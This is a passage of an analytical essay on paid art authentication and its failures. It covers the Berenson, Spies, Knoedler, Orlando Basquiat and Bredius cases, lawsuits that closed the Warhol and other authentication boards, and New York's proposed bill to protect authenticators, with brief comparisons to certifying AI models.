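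Whether Berenson gets a share of the price or of the profit matters less than it seems. Suppose Duveen has bought a picture for $100,000 and can sell it for $120,000 with a hesitant attribution from Berenson or $200,000 with a firm one. With 25% of the price, Berenson gets $30,000 for the hesitant attribution and $50,000 for the firm one. With 25% of the profit, he gets $5,000 or $25,000. The firm attribution earns him an extra $20,000 in both cases.

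Berenson also took money from dealers while advising buyers. In 1905 he recommended an El Greco to the Metropolitan Museum of Art and, according to the Dictionary of Art Historians, collected more than $3,000 on the sale without the museum's knowledge.

The art historian John Pope-Hennessy, who was in charge of Duveen's archive for ten years, defended Berenson in The New York Review of Books in 1987. He conceded that a hesitant attribution was useless to Duveen, and that Berenson's tentative opinions tended to become firmer once a picture was for sale. But he thought the opinions were honest. In 1927, when Duveen's firm wanted two portraits from Ferrara attributed to a different artist, Berenson's wife replied that he would not sacrifice his principles to a temporary advantage. Pope-Hennessy also argued that Berenson's method restrained him, because one false attribution would lead to others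 for similar pictures and distort the artist's whole catalogue. This defence addresses Berenson's choice of artist better than his stated certainty, since an expert who refuses to give a false name can still overstate his confidence in a plausible one.

Getty's *Finding aid for the Duveen Brothers Records* (2025) describes a bound "X book" in which the firm recorded paintings that Berenson authenticated and Duveen sold between 1910 and 1927. It also describes files in which Berenson appears under the code name "Doris". Pope-Hennessy insisted that the arrangement was never secret, since he had heard of it while still at school. The code name doesn't refute him, because the firm coded many of its cables. But gossip in the art world is not the same as disclosure to buyers, and Carver reports that Berenson suffered a catastrophic loss of prestige when the agreement became public during his lifetime,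 which would be odd if everyone had already known.

The partnership ended in 1937. Duveen had bought a Nativity from the Allendale family and wanted Berenson to attribute it to Giorgione, the rarest and most valuable name available. Gayford recounts that Berenson angrily refused, although Duveen's fees had paid for his villa and lifestyle. Duveen still sold the picture to the Kress Foundation the next year, and the National Gallery of Art in Washington now catalogues it as a Giorgione. So in his best-known act of independence, Berenson probably rejected a correct attribution that also suited Duveen's commercial interests.

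Schwartz (2016), in *The transparent connoisseur 4*, checked Berenson's judgment more systematically by comparing his published attributions of 87 pictures he owned with those in a modern scholarly catalogue. The catalogue accepts 45 and rejects 42. Schwartz finds that when they differ, Berenson nearly always named a better and more valuable artist. In 1916 Berenson bought a Lamentation as a work of Giovanni Bellini's school, then for decades published it as by Bellini himself, even after another scholar had called it modest. It is now attributed to Michele da Verona.

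Berenson kept the existing attribution for 64 of the 87 pictures, and 38 of those attributions still stand. For the other 23 he proposed a new one. Three of his proposals still stand, four were near misses, and 16 have failed. This success rate is low, but he probably proposed new attributions mainly for the difficult pictures. Schwartz also had to guess the original label in many cases.

An upward error also doesn't prove that ownership biased Berenson. Sellers label pictures optimistically, so an owner who accepted their labels would also make mostly upward errors. Berenson also downgraded a panel bought as a Giotto to studio work, and the catalogue now attributes it to Giotto and workshop. A better test would compare his record on these pictures with his record on similar ones he had no stake in, but Schwartz knew of no such study. Schwartz thinks Berenson need not have been lying, because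 people more easily convince themselves of things that benefit them.

### Werner Spies and the forged Max Ernsts

Wolfgang Beltracchi's forgeries included paintings in the style of the Surrealist Max Ernst. To sell them, he and his partners needed the approval of Werner Spies, a former museum director at the Centre Pompidou in Paris and the leading authority on Ernst. Spies approved seven of the fakes, according to MoneyWeek's *Profile of Wolfgang Beltracchi*.

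According to German press reports, Spies received about €400,000 in commissions from sales of the forged Ernsts. A commission on a sale is contingent pay, because a painting normally doesn't sell if the expert refuses to authenticate it. The reports don't establish that Spies suspected the paintings were forged, and he later called Beltracchi a brilliant forger.

His approval let the pictures sell at the top of the market. DW reported that *La Forêt (2)* sold for €4.9 million and went to the publisher Daniel Filipacchi, an experienced collector of Surrealism. The Art Newspaper (2011), citing the police, reported that another forged Ernst, *La Horde*, failed to sell at auction in 2006 but later sold to the Würth Collection for €2.7 million. A third, *Tremblement de terre*, sold for $1.1 million at Sotheby's in November 2009.

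One expert's approval had so much influence because other people stopped checking. Bandle (2015) explains in *Fake or Fortune?* that the art market tends to recognise a single authority for each artist, whose opinion overrides any dissent. Auction houses consult that authority and only occasionally test works in a laboratory. The National's *Fraud case involving 50 allegedly forged modern paintings exposes art world gullibility* reported accusations that the auctioneers had skipped proper checks in their eagerness for lucrative sales. Christie's called the case highly unusual and complex.

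In 2006, a Cologne auction house sold a painting attributed to Heinrich Campendonk and dated 1914 for nearly €2.9 million. The buyer had it analysed, and the laboratory found titanium white, a pigment not available to painters in 1914. Suspicion then spread to other works with the same invented provenance. Prosecutors charged Beltracchi and three others over 14 fakes that had cost buyers an estimated €34.1 million, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2011.

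In a civil suit over *Tremblement de terre*, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered Spies in 2013 to pay about €650,000 in damages, Dispute Resolution Germany reported. The Versailles appeal court reversed this in December 2015. The Art Newspaper's *Judgment against Max Ernst expert Werner Spies overturned in appeal* reports that the court held that someone who writes a catalogue raisonné and gives an opinion outside a particular sale has less responsibility than an expert consulted for a sale. The judges also accepted that such a writer cannot test every picture, because testing is expensive and requires removing fragments. Benhamou-Huet reports that France's highest court later cleared Spies too.

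That reasoning suits a scholar who has no part in selling the works much better than one who earns commissions. However, the ruling was about a single painting and doesn't settle what effect the commissions had on his judgement of the others.

### The Knoedler gallery

The Knoedler gallery had traded in New York since 1846. In the 1990s Glafira Rosales, a little-known Long Island dealer, began bringing it unrecorded paintings attributed to Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other Abstract Expressionists. The gallery sold 32 of them between 1994 and 2008, all forgeries, according to the judge's opinion in a buyers' lawsuit, *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015). Other accounts put the total at about 40 because they include works Rosales supplied outside those sales. In the opinion, the judge explains why the case should go to a jury, so he interprets disputed evidence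 in the buyers' favour and does not give a verdict.

Knoedler earned about $80 million from the Rosales works, according to the Center for Art Law's *WYWH* (2016), and passed more than $20 million to its parent company. In 2004 Domenico and Eleanore De Sole paid about $8.3 million for a fake Rothko that had cost the gallery $950,000, a mark-up of over 770 percent. In The Art Newspaper's *Red flags were flying around Knoedler fakes, experts testify*, the dealer Martha Parrish put a normal profit at 20 to 30 percent and said a responsible dealer would "run like hell" if offered such a hoard.

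Much of the money went to people inside the gallery. In May 1998 the owner raised the salary of its president, Ann Freedman, and increased her profit share from 10 to 15 percent. Knoedler also paid E. A. Carmean, a former curator at the National Gallery of Art, to research where the paintings came from. He never found a document to support the story but still believed in the works, telling the court "Your eyes can't lie to you" (The Art Newspaper, 2016). Rehs Galleries' *In Knoedler Art Fraud Trial, Expert Testimony on Fakes Weighs Heavily* (2016), a dealer's summary of press coverage, mentions undisclosed consulting fees to some experts who authenticated other forgeries from the group, but gives no names or amounts.

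Freedman gave the De Soles a list of 11 experts who had "viewed" their painting. artnet News' *Domenico De Sole's Background Questioned* reports that De Sole was fairly certain Freedman had said "authenticated" in conversation. By the time Parrish testified, seven of the 11 had told the court that they had not authenticated the painting.

The experts' actual involvement varied. *Rothko specialist and son testify they never authenticated fake painting* (Gilbert, 2016) reports that the Rothko scholar David Anfam said he never saw the painting, and that Freedman sent him a photographic transparency, unasked, more than a year after the sale. The artist's son, Christopher Rothko, had told Freedman the painting was "beautiful" but said no more because he did not want to end up in court. Jack Flam, the head of the Motherwell foundation, could not remember seeing it and pointed out he was no expert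 on Rothko.

Knoedler used the promise of future scholarship in the same way. Gardephe quotes invoices stating that Anfam's forthcoming catalogue of Rothko's works on paper would include the picture being sold. Anfam testified that he was not working on any such catalogue.

By 2016 nobody wanted to have endorsed the pictures, so the experts had reason to play down what they had said. The art lawyer Spencer (2020) writes that the forgeries fooled a large number of sophisticated experts, and lists some of their later explanations, such as having "just glanced" at a work. Kallir relates that the painter Frank Stella found the Rosales pictures "too good to be true" but still believed in the collection as a whole. So the list of experts probably included both people who had been deceived and people who had expressed no view, and the buyers could not tell them apart.

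Some people doubted the paintings almost from the start. In 1994 and 1995, the family of the painter Richard Diebenkorn told Freedman that at least two of the five Diebenkorns from Rosales looked wrong. Knoedler sold three of the five afterwards and never submitted any of them to the committee preparing the artist's catalogue. In 2003, a year before the De Soles bought their Rothko, the nonprofit International Foundation for Art Research declined to accept as genuine a supposed Pollock that a buyer had sent it, and questioned the story of the painting's origin.

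The story at first was that the unnamed collector, "Mr. X", had bought through the artist Alfonso Ossorio, but Freedman later told Flam that the middleman had been a dealer called David Herbert. The gallery's research found no evidence for the Ossorio connection, and Freedman eventually testified that she and the gallery had themselves first "surmised" it.

Flam became suspicious of the Motherwells in late 2007 because their signatures were too consistent. He examined two of them and found pristine paint on warped supports. Knoedler agreed to have both tested, and the laboratory found paints that did not exist when the works were supposedly made, on surfaces that someone had smoothed with an electric sander. Freedman did not concede, and suggested that the artists might have had early access to experimental materials.

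The gallery closed in 2011, and in 2013 Rosales admitted that the works were forgeries. The De Soles' case went to trial in January 2016. The conservator James Martin found that their Rothko was a deliberate fake (artnet News, *Conservator Found Rothko Painting in Knoedler Trial to Be a ‘Deliberate Fake’*). Freedman settled on 7 February, before she was due to testify, and the gallery settled soon afterwards, so no jury decided what either had known. Freedman has always maintained that she believed the paintings were genuine. She and her husband had bought one of the forged Motherwells from Rosales, though they risked only $15,000.

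### The Basquiats at the Orlando Museum of Art

In February 2022 the Orlando Museum of Art in Florida opened an exhibition of 25 paintings on cardboard attributed to Jean-Michel Basquiat, who died in 1988. The owners said Basquiat had sold them in 1982 to the television writer Thad Mumford, who left them in a storage unit until someone bought its contents in 2012. If genuine, the paintings were worth perhaps $100 million.

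The owners had asked a Basquiat scholar, Jordana Moore Saggese, for a report in 2017 and paid her $60,000. By her public account, she worked from photographs, rejected nine works outright, and thought others could be Basquiat's but said she would have to see them in person. The museum's director, Aaron De Groft, still cited her as one of the experts who supported the collection.

Before the FBI's investigation became public, Saggese asked the museum to leave her name out of the show. De Groft replied by asking whether she wanted people to know that she had received $60,000, then told her, "Shut up. You took the money," according to the FBI's search warrant affidavit.

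The fee does not seem to have bought a favourable opinion, since she rejected a good part of the works she was shown. But it gave the people promoting the works leverage over her afterwards. De Groft's threat depended on the payment being embarrassing, so it would have had much less force if her report had disclosed the fee.

*The New York Times* reported in the month of the opening that one painting was on a piece of a FedEx box printed in a typeface that the company did not use until 1994, six years after Basquiat's death. According to the affidavit, Mumford, who had since died, had told the FBI years earlier that he never bought any Basquiats. Agents seized all 25 works in June 2022, and the museum dismissed De Groft within days. In 2023 a Los Angeles auctioneer, Michael Barzman, admitted that he and another man had made the pictures, some in as little as five minutes. The museum sued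 De Groft, alleging that he had expected a share of the proceeds from a sale. He denied wrongdoing.

### Abraham Bredius and the forged Vermeers

In 1937 a Dutch lawyer took *The Supper at Emmaus*, a forgery painted and owned by Han van Meegeren, to Abraham Bredius, who was then in his eighties and living in Monaco. Bredius was a former director of the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague and had made his name partly by recognising neglected Dutch pictures. The lawyer told him, apparently in good faith, that the painting belonged to a family who needed to sell it discreetly.

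Bredius declared the picture a masterpiece by Vermeer and published it as such in *The Burlington Magazine* that November. His article expressed no doubt about the attribution, and a group of Dutch donors soon paid about 520,000 guilders to buy the picture for a museum in Rotterdam.

Accounts of the affair don't mention Bredius receiving a fee or a share of the price. He had inherited a fortune and gave pictures to museums, so he had little need for either. But the painting offered him a last great discovery in his old age. Scholars had guessed that Vermeer painted more religious pictures when young, under the influence of Caravaggio, and van Meegeren had designed the forgery to confirm that guess.

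Staff at the Paris branch of Duveen, the art dealers, inspected the painting in October 1937. Although they knew Bredius had certified it, they cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". They were considering buying it, so a mistake would have cost the firm money. A financial interest can make an expert's judgment more accurate when the expert works for the buyer. But the firm had no duty to warn anyone else, and the museum bought the painting.

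After the war, the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a "Vermeer" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and in 1945 he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. *Risky Business* (Dixon and Shufro, 2021) recounts that experts did not believe him until he painted another under supervision. Chemists then found a modern synthetic resin in the paint of his forgeries. In 1947, the year after Bredius died, a court sentenced van Meegeren to one year in prison, but he died before serving it.

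Bredius was as wrong as any expert in these cases, and his approval helped the seller just as much. Removing financial incentives from authentication would therefore not prevent errors like his.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Stake of those who vouched | What buyers or the public received | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berenson | Share of Duveen's sales or profits | Firm attributions | Later scholarship, the dealer's archive |
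| Spies | Reported commissions on sales | Approval by the leading authority | Pigment tests |
| Knoedler | Profit share for the gallery's president, pay for some experts | A list of experts who had "viewed" a work | Another artist's specialist, laboratory tests |
| Orlando | $60,000 fee | The favourable part of a qualified report | A journalist, the FBI |
| Bredius | No known payment | An unqualified article | The forger's confession |

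Berenson, Freedman and, reportedly, Spies received pay that depended on a sale. All three therefore had reason to prefer certainty, although Freedman was not an outside expert. Avoiding such pay does not guarantee caution. Saggese and Carmean were both paid without any reported share in a sale. Saggese rejected some works and reserved judgement on the rest, but Carmean believed the Knoedler paintings were genuine even though no documents supported their story.

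Sellers can misuse an honest expert's opinion by quoting it selectively. They have left out a scholar's reservations, presented looking at a picture as approving it, and announced catalogue entries that the supposed author had never planned. Christopher Rothko's one polite word ended up supporting the forgery because he was afraid to say more. In *This is bad news for people who spend millions on art* (Perman, 2015), the New York lawyer Donn Zaretsky says some people think the Knoedler affair could have been avoided if others had dared to speak up. An expert can guard against misquotation by publishing the whole opinion, including its limits, and by keeping the right to correct anyone who misuses it. The same precautions make sense for an AI evaluator whose findings a developer summarises in a system card.

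Sellers also avoided experts who might reject a work. Knoedler did not consult the Diebenkorn committee, and it kept selling after the family objected. Bandle describes a market that recognises one authority for each artist. A seller who has won over that authority has little need to avoid other experts. Bandle would prefer open debate among several experts, which might have helped in Rotterdam, where a correct negative opinion appeared only in a dealer's cables.

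Outsiders, rather than the experts who had approved them, exposed the forgeries, usually with physical evidence and often late. Knoedler sold the Rosales forgeries for 14 years, and a delay that long makes the fear of exposure a much weaker deterrent. Most of the exposures also depended on physical access to the object. The owner of a painting can send it to any laboratory, but an AI developer's customers usually have only black-box access to a model, so fewer people can prove the model's certifier wrong.

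### Why the cases give no rate of capture

These are famous failures, and nobody writes up the thousands of paid opinions that turned out to be right. Four of the five cases involve paid experts, but that alone is weak evidence that payment affects their judgment. If sellers paid for 90 percent of all opinions and payment had no effect, four or five of the five cases would probably still involve paid experts. Estimating the effect of payment requires knowing how often paid and unpaid experts are wrong about similar works.

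Exposure is also selective. A forgery may still be hanging in a museum if the forger used the right pigments and kept quiet. Genuine pictures that experts wrongly rejected are missing from the case reports because they usually just fail to sell. Investigators look hardest for payments to experts after something has gone wrong, so payments to experts who were right tend to stay unknown.

Opinions differ widely on how common forgeries are. Kallir (2018) argues in *Art authentication is not an exact science* that the Beltracchi and Knoedler cases make the problem look more widespread than it is, because most forgeries are cheap and somebody usually catches them before they reach the expensive end of the market. Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum, estimated that 40 percent of works on sale under famous names were fakes, according to Paul Solman's introduction to an earlier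 essay by Kallir. Kallir sees many fakes, but only those people bring to her gallery, and Hoving's figure comes without a method. Neither estimate separates mistakes caused by money from mistakes like Bredius's.

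## Court records: lawsuits and the closing of art authentication boards

Buyers of forgeries usually sue the seller, as Knoedler's customers did. Most people who sue experts are owners whose works the expert refused to accept. Court records are therefore a poor guide to how often experts approve fakes, but they show the consequences an expert can face for refusing, and they sometimes include private papers that scholars could not have obtained otherwise.

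### What an owner can sue an expert for

American law gives owners several possible claims against an expert who rejects their artwork. In a disparagement claim, the owner argues that the expert made a false statement about the work in bad faith and that it cost the owner money. A negligence claim requires that the expert owed the owner a duty of care, and a fraud claim requires that the expert knowingly deceived the owner. In an antitrust claim, the owner alleges that the expert kept the work off the market to protect the price of rival works, which is most plausible when an artist's foundation both judges works and sells them.

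Hahn v. Duveen, the most famous of these cases, was about disparagement. In the early 1920s a reporter told Joseph Duveen, Berenson's business partner, that a Leonardo da Vinci called *La Belle Ferronière* was about to go on sale in America. *The Man of La Belle Ferroniere* (Nanol, 2013) recounts that Duveen immediately denied it was genuine, because he knew the original hung in the Louvre. The owner, Andrée Hahn, sued him for $500,000, saying his denial had cost her a $225,000 sale to the Kansas City Art Institute.

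Duveen assembled some of Europe's leading experts in his defence, including Berenson, whom he was then paying. Hahn had one expert. The case reached a New York jury in February 1929. According to Time's *Art*, the jurors heard 21 days of evidence and deliberated for 14 hours but could not agree. Nanol adds that they expressed distrust of connoisseurs. The judge refused to dismiss the suit because, according to PastPaperHero's case brief *Hahn v. Duveen*, the evidence was so contradictory that a reasonable jury could have found for either side. Duveen paid Hahn $60,000 rather than face a second trial.

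He was almost certainly right about the picture, which sold for about $1.5 million in 2010, far below the price of a real Leonardo. But he was also a rival dealer who often disparaged other dealers' pictures, so Hahn had good reason to doubt his motives.

Owners have mostly done worse since then. In *Kirby v. Wildenstein* (Sand, 1992), a federal judge ruled without a trial against the owner of a Jean Béraud painting who had sued the expert Daniel Wildenstein for disparagement. In the Second Circuit's *Boule v. Hutton* (2003), the owners of paintings they believed to be by Lazar Khidekel had sued the artist's family, which was selling its own collection of his work. The trial judge found that the family had falsely, and in bad faith, denied giving the owners certificates for some of the paintings. But she awarded only nominal damages, and the owners lost on the main question because they could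 not prove that Khidekel had painted the works. An owner who sues over a credence good has to prove something nobody can settle, which protects both honest and dishonest experts.

*Thome v. Alexander & Louisa Calder Foundation* (Saxe, 2009) concerned whether a foundation has a duty to authenticate an owner's work. The conductor Joel Thome had stage sets that he said the sculptor Alexander Calder had approved in the 1970s for a revival of Erik Satie's *Socrate*. The Calder Foundation would not give an opinion on them or put them in its catalogue raisonné, and Courthouse News reports that Thome missed several chances to sell. He suggested that the foundation might want to buy the sets cheaply. A New York appeal court upheld the dismissal of all his claims. *Courts cannot dictate authentication board's decisions, case concerning Calder works finds* (Lufkin, 2010) explains that, under the ruling,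 a court cannot tell a foundation what to consider authentic or what to include in its catalogue. The same appeal court repeated in a 2013 case against the Warhol board that "the market place is the appropriate place to resolve authentication disputes", as Center for Art Law's *Appealing Decision in Thompson v. Warhol* (2013) reports. This does little to help an owner whose complaint is that the market follows the foundation.

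The same deference can protect an expert who approves too generously. Copyright Litigation Blog (2009) describes a suit by the buyer of a Gauguin, who alleged that another defendant named Wildenstein had issued an inflated appraisal while owning a share of the painting, which would be a plain conflict of interest. The trial judge dismissed the case because the appraisal was an opinion and the two sides had no contract. Two of the appeal judges dissented.

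### The Warhol board and the red self-portrait

After Andy Warhol died in 1987, two of his associates, Fred Hughes and Vincent Fremont, formed the Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, a charity that funds its grants by selling his work. In 1995 the foundation set up an authentication board. The board could accept a work, reject it or give no opinion for the time being. It stamped "DENIED" in red ink on the back of works it rejected. According to Perman, the board examined about 6,000 works in 16 years.

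The board met in secret and usually gave no reasons. Its lawyer, Ronald Spencer, said in 2003 that giving reasons would provide "a roadmap for forgers", The Art Newspaper reports. This argument makes sense when the reason is a flaw in the forgery, because a forger who learned that a pigment was wrong would change it. It is less convincing when the objection is about how an artist ran his studio in 1965, which a forger cannot change.

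The most famous dispute was of that kind. In 1989 the film producer Joe Simon-Whelan paid $195,000 for a red self-portrait that Hughes and Fremont had both authenticated before the board existed. In 2001 Simon-Whelan had a chance to sell it for $2 million, and by his account Fremont repeatedly urged him to submit it to the board. The board rejected it. He spent more than a year documenting its history and resubmitted it in 2003, but the board rejected it again. The board sent him an explanation in May 2004.

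Both sides broadly agreed on how the picture was made. Warhol gave the publisher Richard Ekstract the transparent film for a self-portrait in return for video equipment, and Ekstract took the film to a commercial printer, who produced a set of identical pictures. The critic Richard Dorment argued in The New York Review of Books that Warhol had authorised the series, because he had signed, dated and dedicated one of the pictures to his dealer and let it appear on the cover of his first catalogue raisonné in 1970. The board acknowledged the signature but rejected that picture too. Spencer told The New York Sun that an artist has to be involved in supervising and executing a work, as well as in conceiving it. In *Andy Warhol*, Comenas supports the board, noting that nobody has found any paperwork about the series in Warhol's archives. Dorment has the stronger case because of the signed picture,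 but much of the disagreement is about what counts as a Warhol. Somebody has to settle that before judging a picture, and the same is true of what counts as a "safe" AI model.

Simon-Whelan sued in 2007, alleging a twenty-year conspiracy in which the board rejected genuine works to make Warhols scarcer and raise the value of the foundation's own. In *Simon-Whelan v. The Andy Warhol Foundation For The Visual Arts, Inc* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed his claim that he had overpaid for the picture but let him pursue monopoly and fraud claims over its rejection. Spencer had argued that Simon-Whelan could not bring a monopoly claim because he did not compete with the board in authentication. The judge held that being shut out as a seller of Warhols was enough. The ruling shows only that Simon-Whelan's allegations were plausible, because a judge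 must treat them as true at this stage.

The case never reached trial. Simon-Whelan withdrew it in November 2010 because he had run out of money, according to *Case against Warhol Foundation withdrawn* (Pollock, 2010). The settlement required him to state that there was no evidence of conspiracy, fraud or anticompetitive conduct, but he did not have to give up his belief that the picture was genuine. Because he made the statement when he could no longer afford to continue, it is weak evidence about whether his accusations were true.

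### What the Warhol suits cost

Nearly all accounts of the case put the foundation's legal bill at about $7 million, but they disagree about what the money covered. Pollock attributes it to the Simon-Whelan case. AFAnews includes a parallel suit by another collector, Susan Shaer. The foundation's president, Joel Wachs, told Perman that it was the bill for one year, and Antiques Trade Gazette's *Legal costs kill off Andy Warhol Foundation's vetting board* names the year as 2010. These accounts may be compatible, because most of the bill could have fallen in 2010. In a statement that Artlyst's *Andy Warhol And The Litigious Culture Of A Top Foundation* reprints, Simon-Whelan said the foundation had acknowledged spending up to $450,000 a month, which at that rate would come to $5.4 million a year.

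The board cost only about $500,000 a year to run, according to National Law Review's *Authentication Board to Death by Lawsuits* (2011), so the $7 million legal bill would have paid for 14 years of its work. But spread over 6,000 works, the bill comes to less than $1,200 each, far below the $14,000 per work in the invented example of a certifier who gets sued only for refusing. An owner hoping to sell a picture for $2 million would gladly have paid an extra $1,200 for an opinion.

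The foundation also got most of the money back. Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Wins $6.6 Million Insurance Payment After Six Years* (2013) reports that its insurer agreed to pay about $6.6 million. The insurer had resisted because the policy excluded professional services, which it said included authentication. The foundation could not have counted on this payment when it decided to close the board, since the payment came more than a year later. But the foundation could have afforded the loss, having reported assets of $309 million in 2008, according to Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Kills Antitrust Lawsuit Over Authentication*. A scholar working alone would have had neither the insurance nor the assets.

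### Vincent Fremont's double role

Fremont was a founding member of the board and later attended its meetings as a paid consultant. He was also the foundation's exclusive agent for selling its Warhol paintings, reportedly on a commission of 6 to 10 percent, or $120,000 to $200,000 on a $2 million picture. According to The Art Newspaper, Dorment objected that Fremont could help the board declare a work genuine and then offer it for sale himself.

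The suit produced evidence of something close to this. In 1991 Warhol's estate took back 44 paintings from the heirs of Rupert Jasen Smith, one of his printers, saying they were not by Warhol. Smith had made them without Warhol's knowledge, according to *Where are the 35 "fake" Warhols later reassessed as authentic?* (Dorment, 2013). Over the next ten years Fremont looked at them again, found "less and less that was problematic", and suggested that the board review them. The board rejected them in June 2003, calling the circumstances of their making "inherently dishonest", but accepted some of them that October. The minutes of the October meeting are missing. Fremont admitted under oath that he had later sold works from the group, and said the sales were legitimate because the board had by then declared the works genuine.

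The board reversed itself within four months, on works that belonged to the foundation and that the board's own consultant could sell on commission. It may have had good reasons, since experts often change their minds on a second look. In July of the same year it had rejected Simon-Whelan's portrait for the second time. Dorment's account may overstate the contrast, but if he is right about Smith, the board accepted pictures that Warhol knew nothing about and rejected one that Warhol had arranged. Wachs dismissed the criticisms as "lies, distortions and half-truths" that nobody had proved in court, and Fremont declined to comment.

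The foundation had two conflicts of interest. It owned thousands of Warhols, so it could gain when the board rejected other people's pictures, and because it also sold Warhols, it could gain when the board accepted its own. An outside scholar on a flat fee would have had neither interest. The Arts Desk, reviewing Dorment's later book on the affair, reports that works the foundation owned did not have to go through the board.

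### Basquiat, Haring and the other boards

The committee that authenticated works by Jean-Michel Basquiat announced in January 2012 that it would close that September. It was part of the artist's estate, which his father ran, and it had reviewed more than 2,000 works in 18 years. Center for Art Law's *Authentication Committees Disband* (2012) describes one lawsuit against it. A collector had bought *Fuego Flores* at Sotheby's in 2009 for a hammer price of about £960,000, and the committee declined to rule that it was genuine. The owner sued for up to $5 million. The suit was dismissed, but the work also came to be accepted as authentic. The committee may have finished its research, or the suit may have led it to accept the work sooner, and it is a problem that outsiders cannot tell which.

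The Keith Haring Foundation announced the end of its authentication committee in September 2012, before collectors sued it. The collectors had submitted works in 2007 that they traced to close friends of the artist, and the committee had rejected them. When many of the works were shown in Miami in 2013, the foundation sued the organisers and publicly called the works fakes. The collectors then sued the foundation. Grossman LLP's *Lawsuit Against Keith Haring Foundation Dismissed* (2015) reports that, according to the collectors, staff at Sotheby's, Guernsey's and the Gagosian Gallery believed the works were genuine but were reluctant to handle them against the foundation's wishes.

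The judge dismissed every claim. She found the boycott allegation too vague, and could not see what auction houses would gain by refusing works they believed genuine. She also held that the foundation had no monopoly, partly because it no longer authenticated anything. An appeal court agreed in December 2015, as Grossman LLP's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Collectors' Claims Against Keith Haring Foundation* (2015) reports. Closing the committee thus helped the foundation in court, although it could still make a work hard to sell by calling it a fake. The judge treated the Warhol case as different partly because Haring had no catalogue raisonné. Art Law Report (2015) doubted that the two situations were so different.

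| Board or committee | Closed | Explanation at the time | What became of the suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock-Krasner | 1996 | The catalogue raisonné was complete | Owners lost two antitrust suits |
| Warhol | 2012 | Money should go to artists, not lawyers | Owners dropped two suits and lost a third |
| Basquiat | 2012 | The committee had fulfilled its goal | The owner's suit ended in dismissal, and the work gained acceptance |
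| Haring | 2012 | The money would do more good in other charitable work | Owners sued later and lost |

The Roy Lichtenstein Foundation and the Noguchi Museum also stopped authenticating works. Tarsis, in *The Keith Haring Foundation Announces Its Decision To Disband Authentication Committee*, blames the litigious climate for all of these closures. Perman describes a chain reaction that began with Warhol's board, but includes Jackson Pollock's board, which had closed 15 years before Warhol's.

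The boards closed even though they nearly always won in court. Winning didn't help much because American defendants usually pay their own legal fees whatever the result. The official explanations are partly believable. A committee that has seen 2,000 works by an artist who died at 27 may well have seen most of what exists. But the Warhol, Basquiat and Haring boards all announced their closures within a year of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if each had simply finished its work.

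### What replaced the boards

Much of the boards' authority passed to the catalogue raisonné. Two members of the Warhol board were already leading work on Warhol's catalogue, which the foundation funded. Wachs argued that a catalogue is more comprehensive than a board and, unlike a board, is public. For an owner, omission from a catalogue can have much the same effect as rejection by a board, because the market assumes a missing work is fake. Catalogues can also be sued. Center for Art Law's *Case Review* (2019) covers a suit by the Mayor Gallery against the catalogue raisonné of the painter Agnes Martin. Catalogue editors are still safer than a board, because courts won't order them to include a work. Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026) explains that American judges see such an order as a threat to free speech and academic freedom.

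Auction houses became more careful. *Connoisseurship at risk*, an article by Noh of the auction house Bonhams, warns that the market may reject genuine works when experts are afraid to speak. *Governance under the shadow of the law* (Shortland and Shortland, 2019) argues that litigation pushes certain works out of the market and into "limbo", which restricts supply and raises the price of the rest. This seems to fit the Warhol market, where prices rose sharply after the board closed. The art adviser Todd Levin told Perman that buyers had gained confidence because nobody could add new works to the catalogue. Levin overstated this, since the catalogue's editors had reserved a volume for new discoveries, and prices of contemporary art were rising anyway. But if the closure did make accepted Warhols scarcer, it had the effect that Simon-Whelan had accused the board of seeking.

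Experts who still give opinions often ask the owner to sign a waiver first. Under the Warhol board's waiver, the owner promised not to sue over the opinion, even if it was wrong, and agreed to pay the board's legal costs if the owner or a later buyer did sue. One judge enforced a waiver of this kind for the Pollock-Krasner board and made the owner pay its costs. In Simon-Whelan's case, the judge refused to dismiss the suit because of the waiver, reasoning that such a promise cannot protect people from liability for intentional wrongdoing. That seems right, since a waiver should cover honest mistakes and not fraud. But an owner only has to allege fraud convincingly to get past the waiver, and the expensive part of the case then begins.

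Companies now also sell authentication by software. In 2025 Art Recognition, the Swiss company whose program assessed the Van Gogh self-portrait, published guidelines for the trade with the Center for Art Law, a Brooklyn nonprofit. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*, by Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, sensibly advises developers to disclose their training data, have qualified outsiders vet their models, and report probabilities instead of a bare yes or no. It also warns that a high score is not proof. The document openly describes Art Recognition as a commercial business.

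However, the guidelines have no section on fees or conflicts of interest. They don't cover whether an owner may commission several analyses and show only the best, or whether a company should publish how often it finds in favour of paying clients. These are the obvious questions about any certifier paid by the owner, but a company with paying clients had little reason to raise them. Software also depends on the old authorities, because Popovici and colleagues recommend checking its training examples against catalogues raisonnés. A program trained on the foundation's Warhol catalogue would inherit any mistake the editors had made about the red self-portraits.

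### New York's bills to protect authenticators

New York legislators have been trying to pass a bill to protect art experts since the 2013–14 session. Center for Art Law's *The Shifting Sands of Art Authentication* (2014) described the first bill as "very likely to pass" that year. The state Senate passed a version on 15 June 2015 and again on 11 April 2016, according to *The Effect of Proposed Legislation for Art Authenticators* (Schechter, 2016). The bill never became law, and legislators have reintroduced it in every session since. The current version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1381* (2025), was still in a Senate committee in September 2026.

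The bill would make suits against experts harder to bring and cheaper to defend. An owner would have to set out the facts in detail at the start and prove the case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. An expert who won could recover reasonable legal costs. Wachs had complained to Perman that the 2015 version was "very watered down" because it left the award of costs to the judge. Even a firm right to costs would help an expert only if the owner could pay them. Simon-Whelan could not afford his own lawyers, so he could hardly have paid the foundation's $7 million in costs.

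The bill's conflict-of-interest rule excludes anyone with a financial interest in the work or in a transaction concerning it, but allows payment for the opinion itself. Saggese's $60,000 fee for her report on the Orlando Basquiats would not have disqualified her, but a commission on the sale, like the ones Spies reportedly took, would have. The case reports suggest drawing the line in roughly the same place, between a fee and a share of the proceeds.

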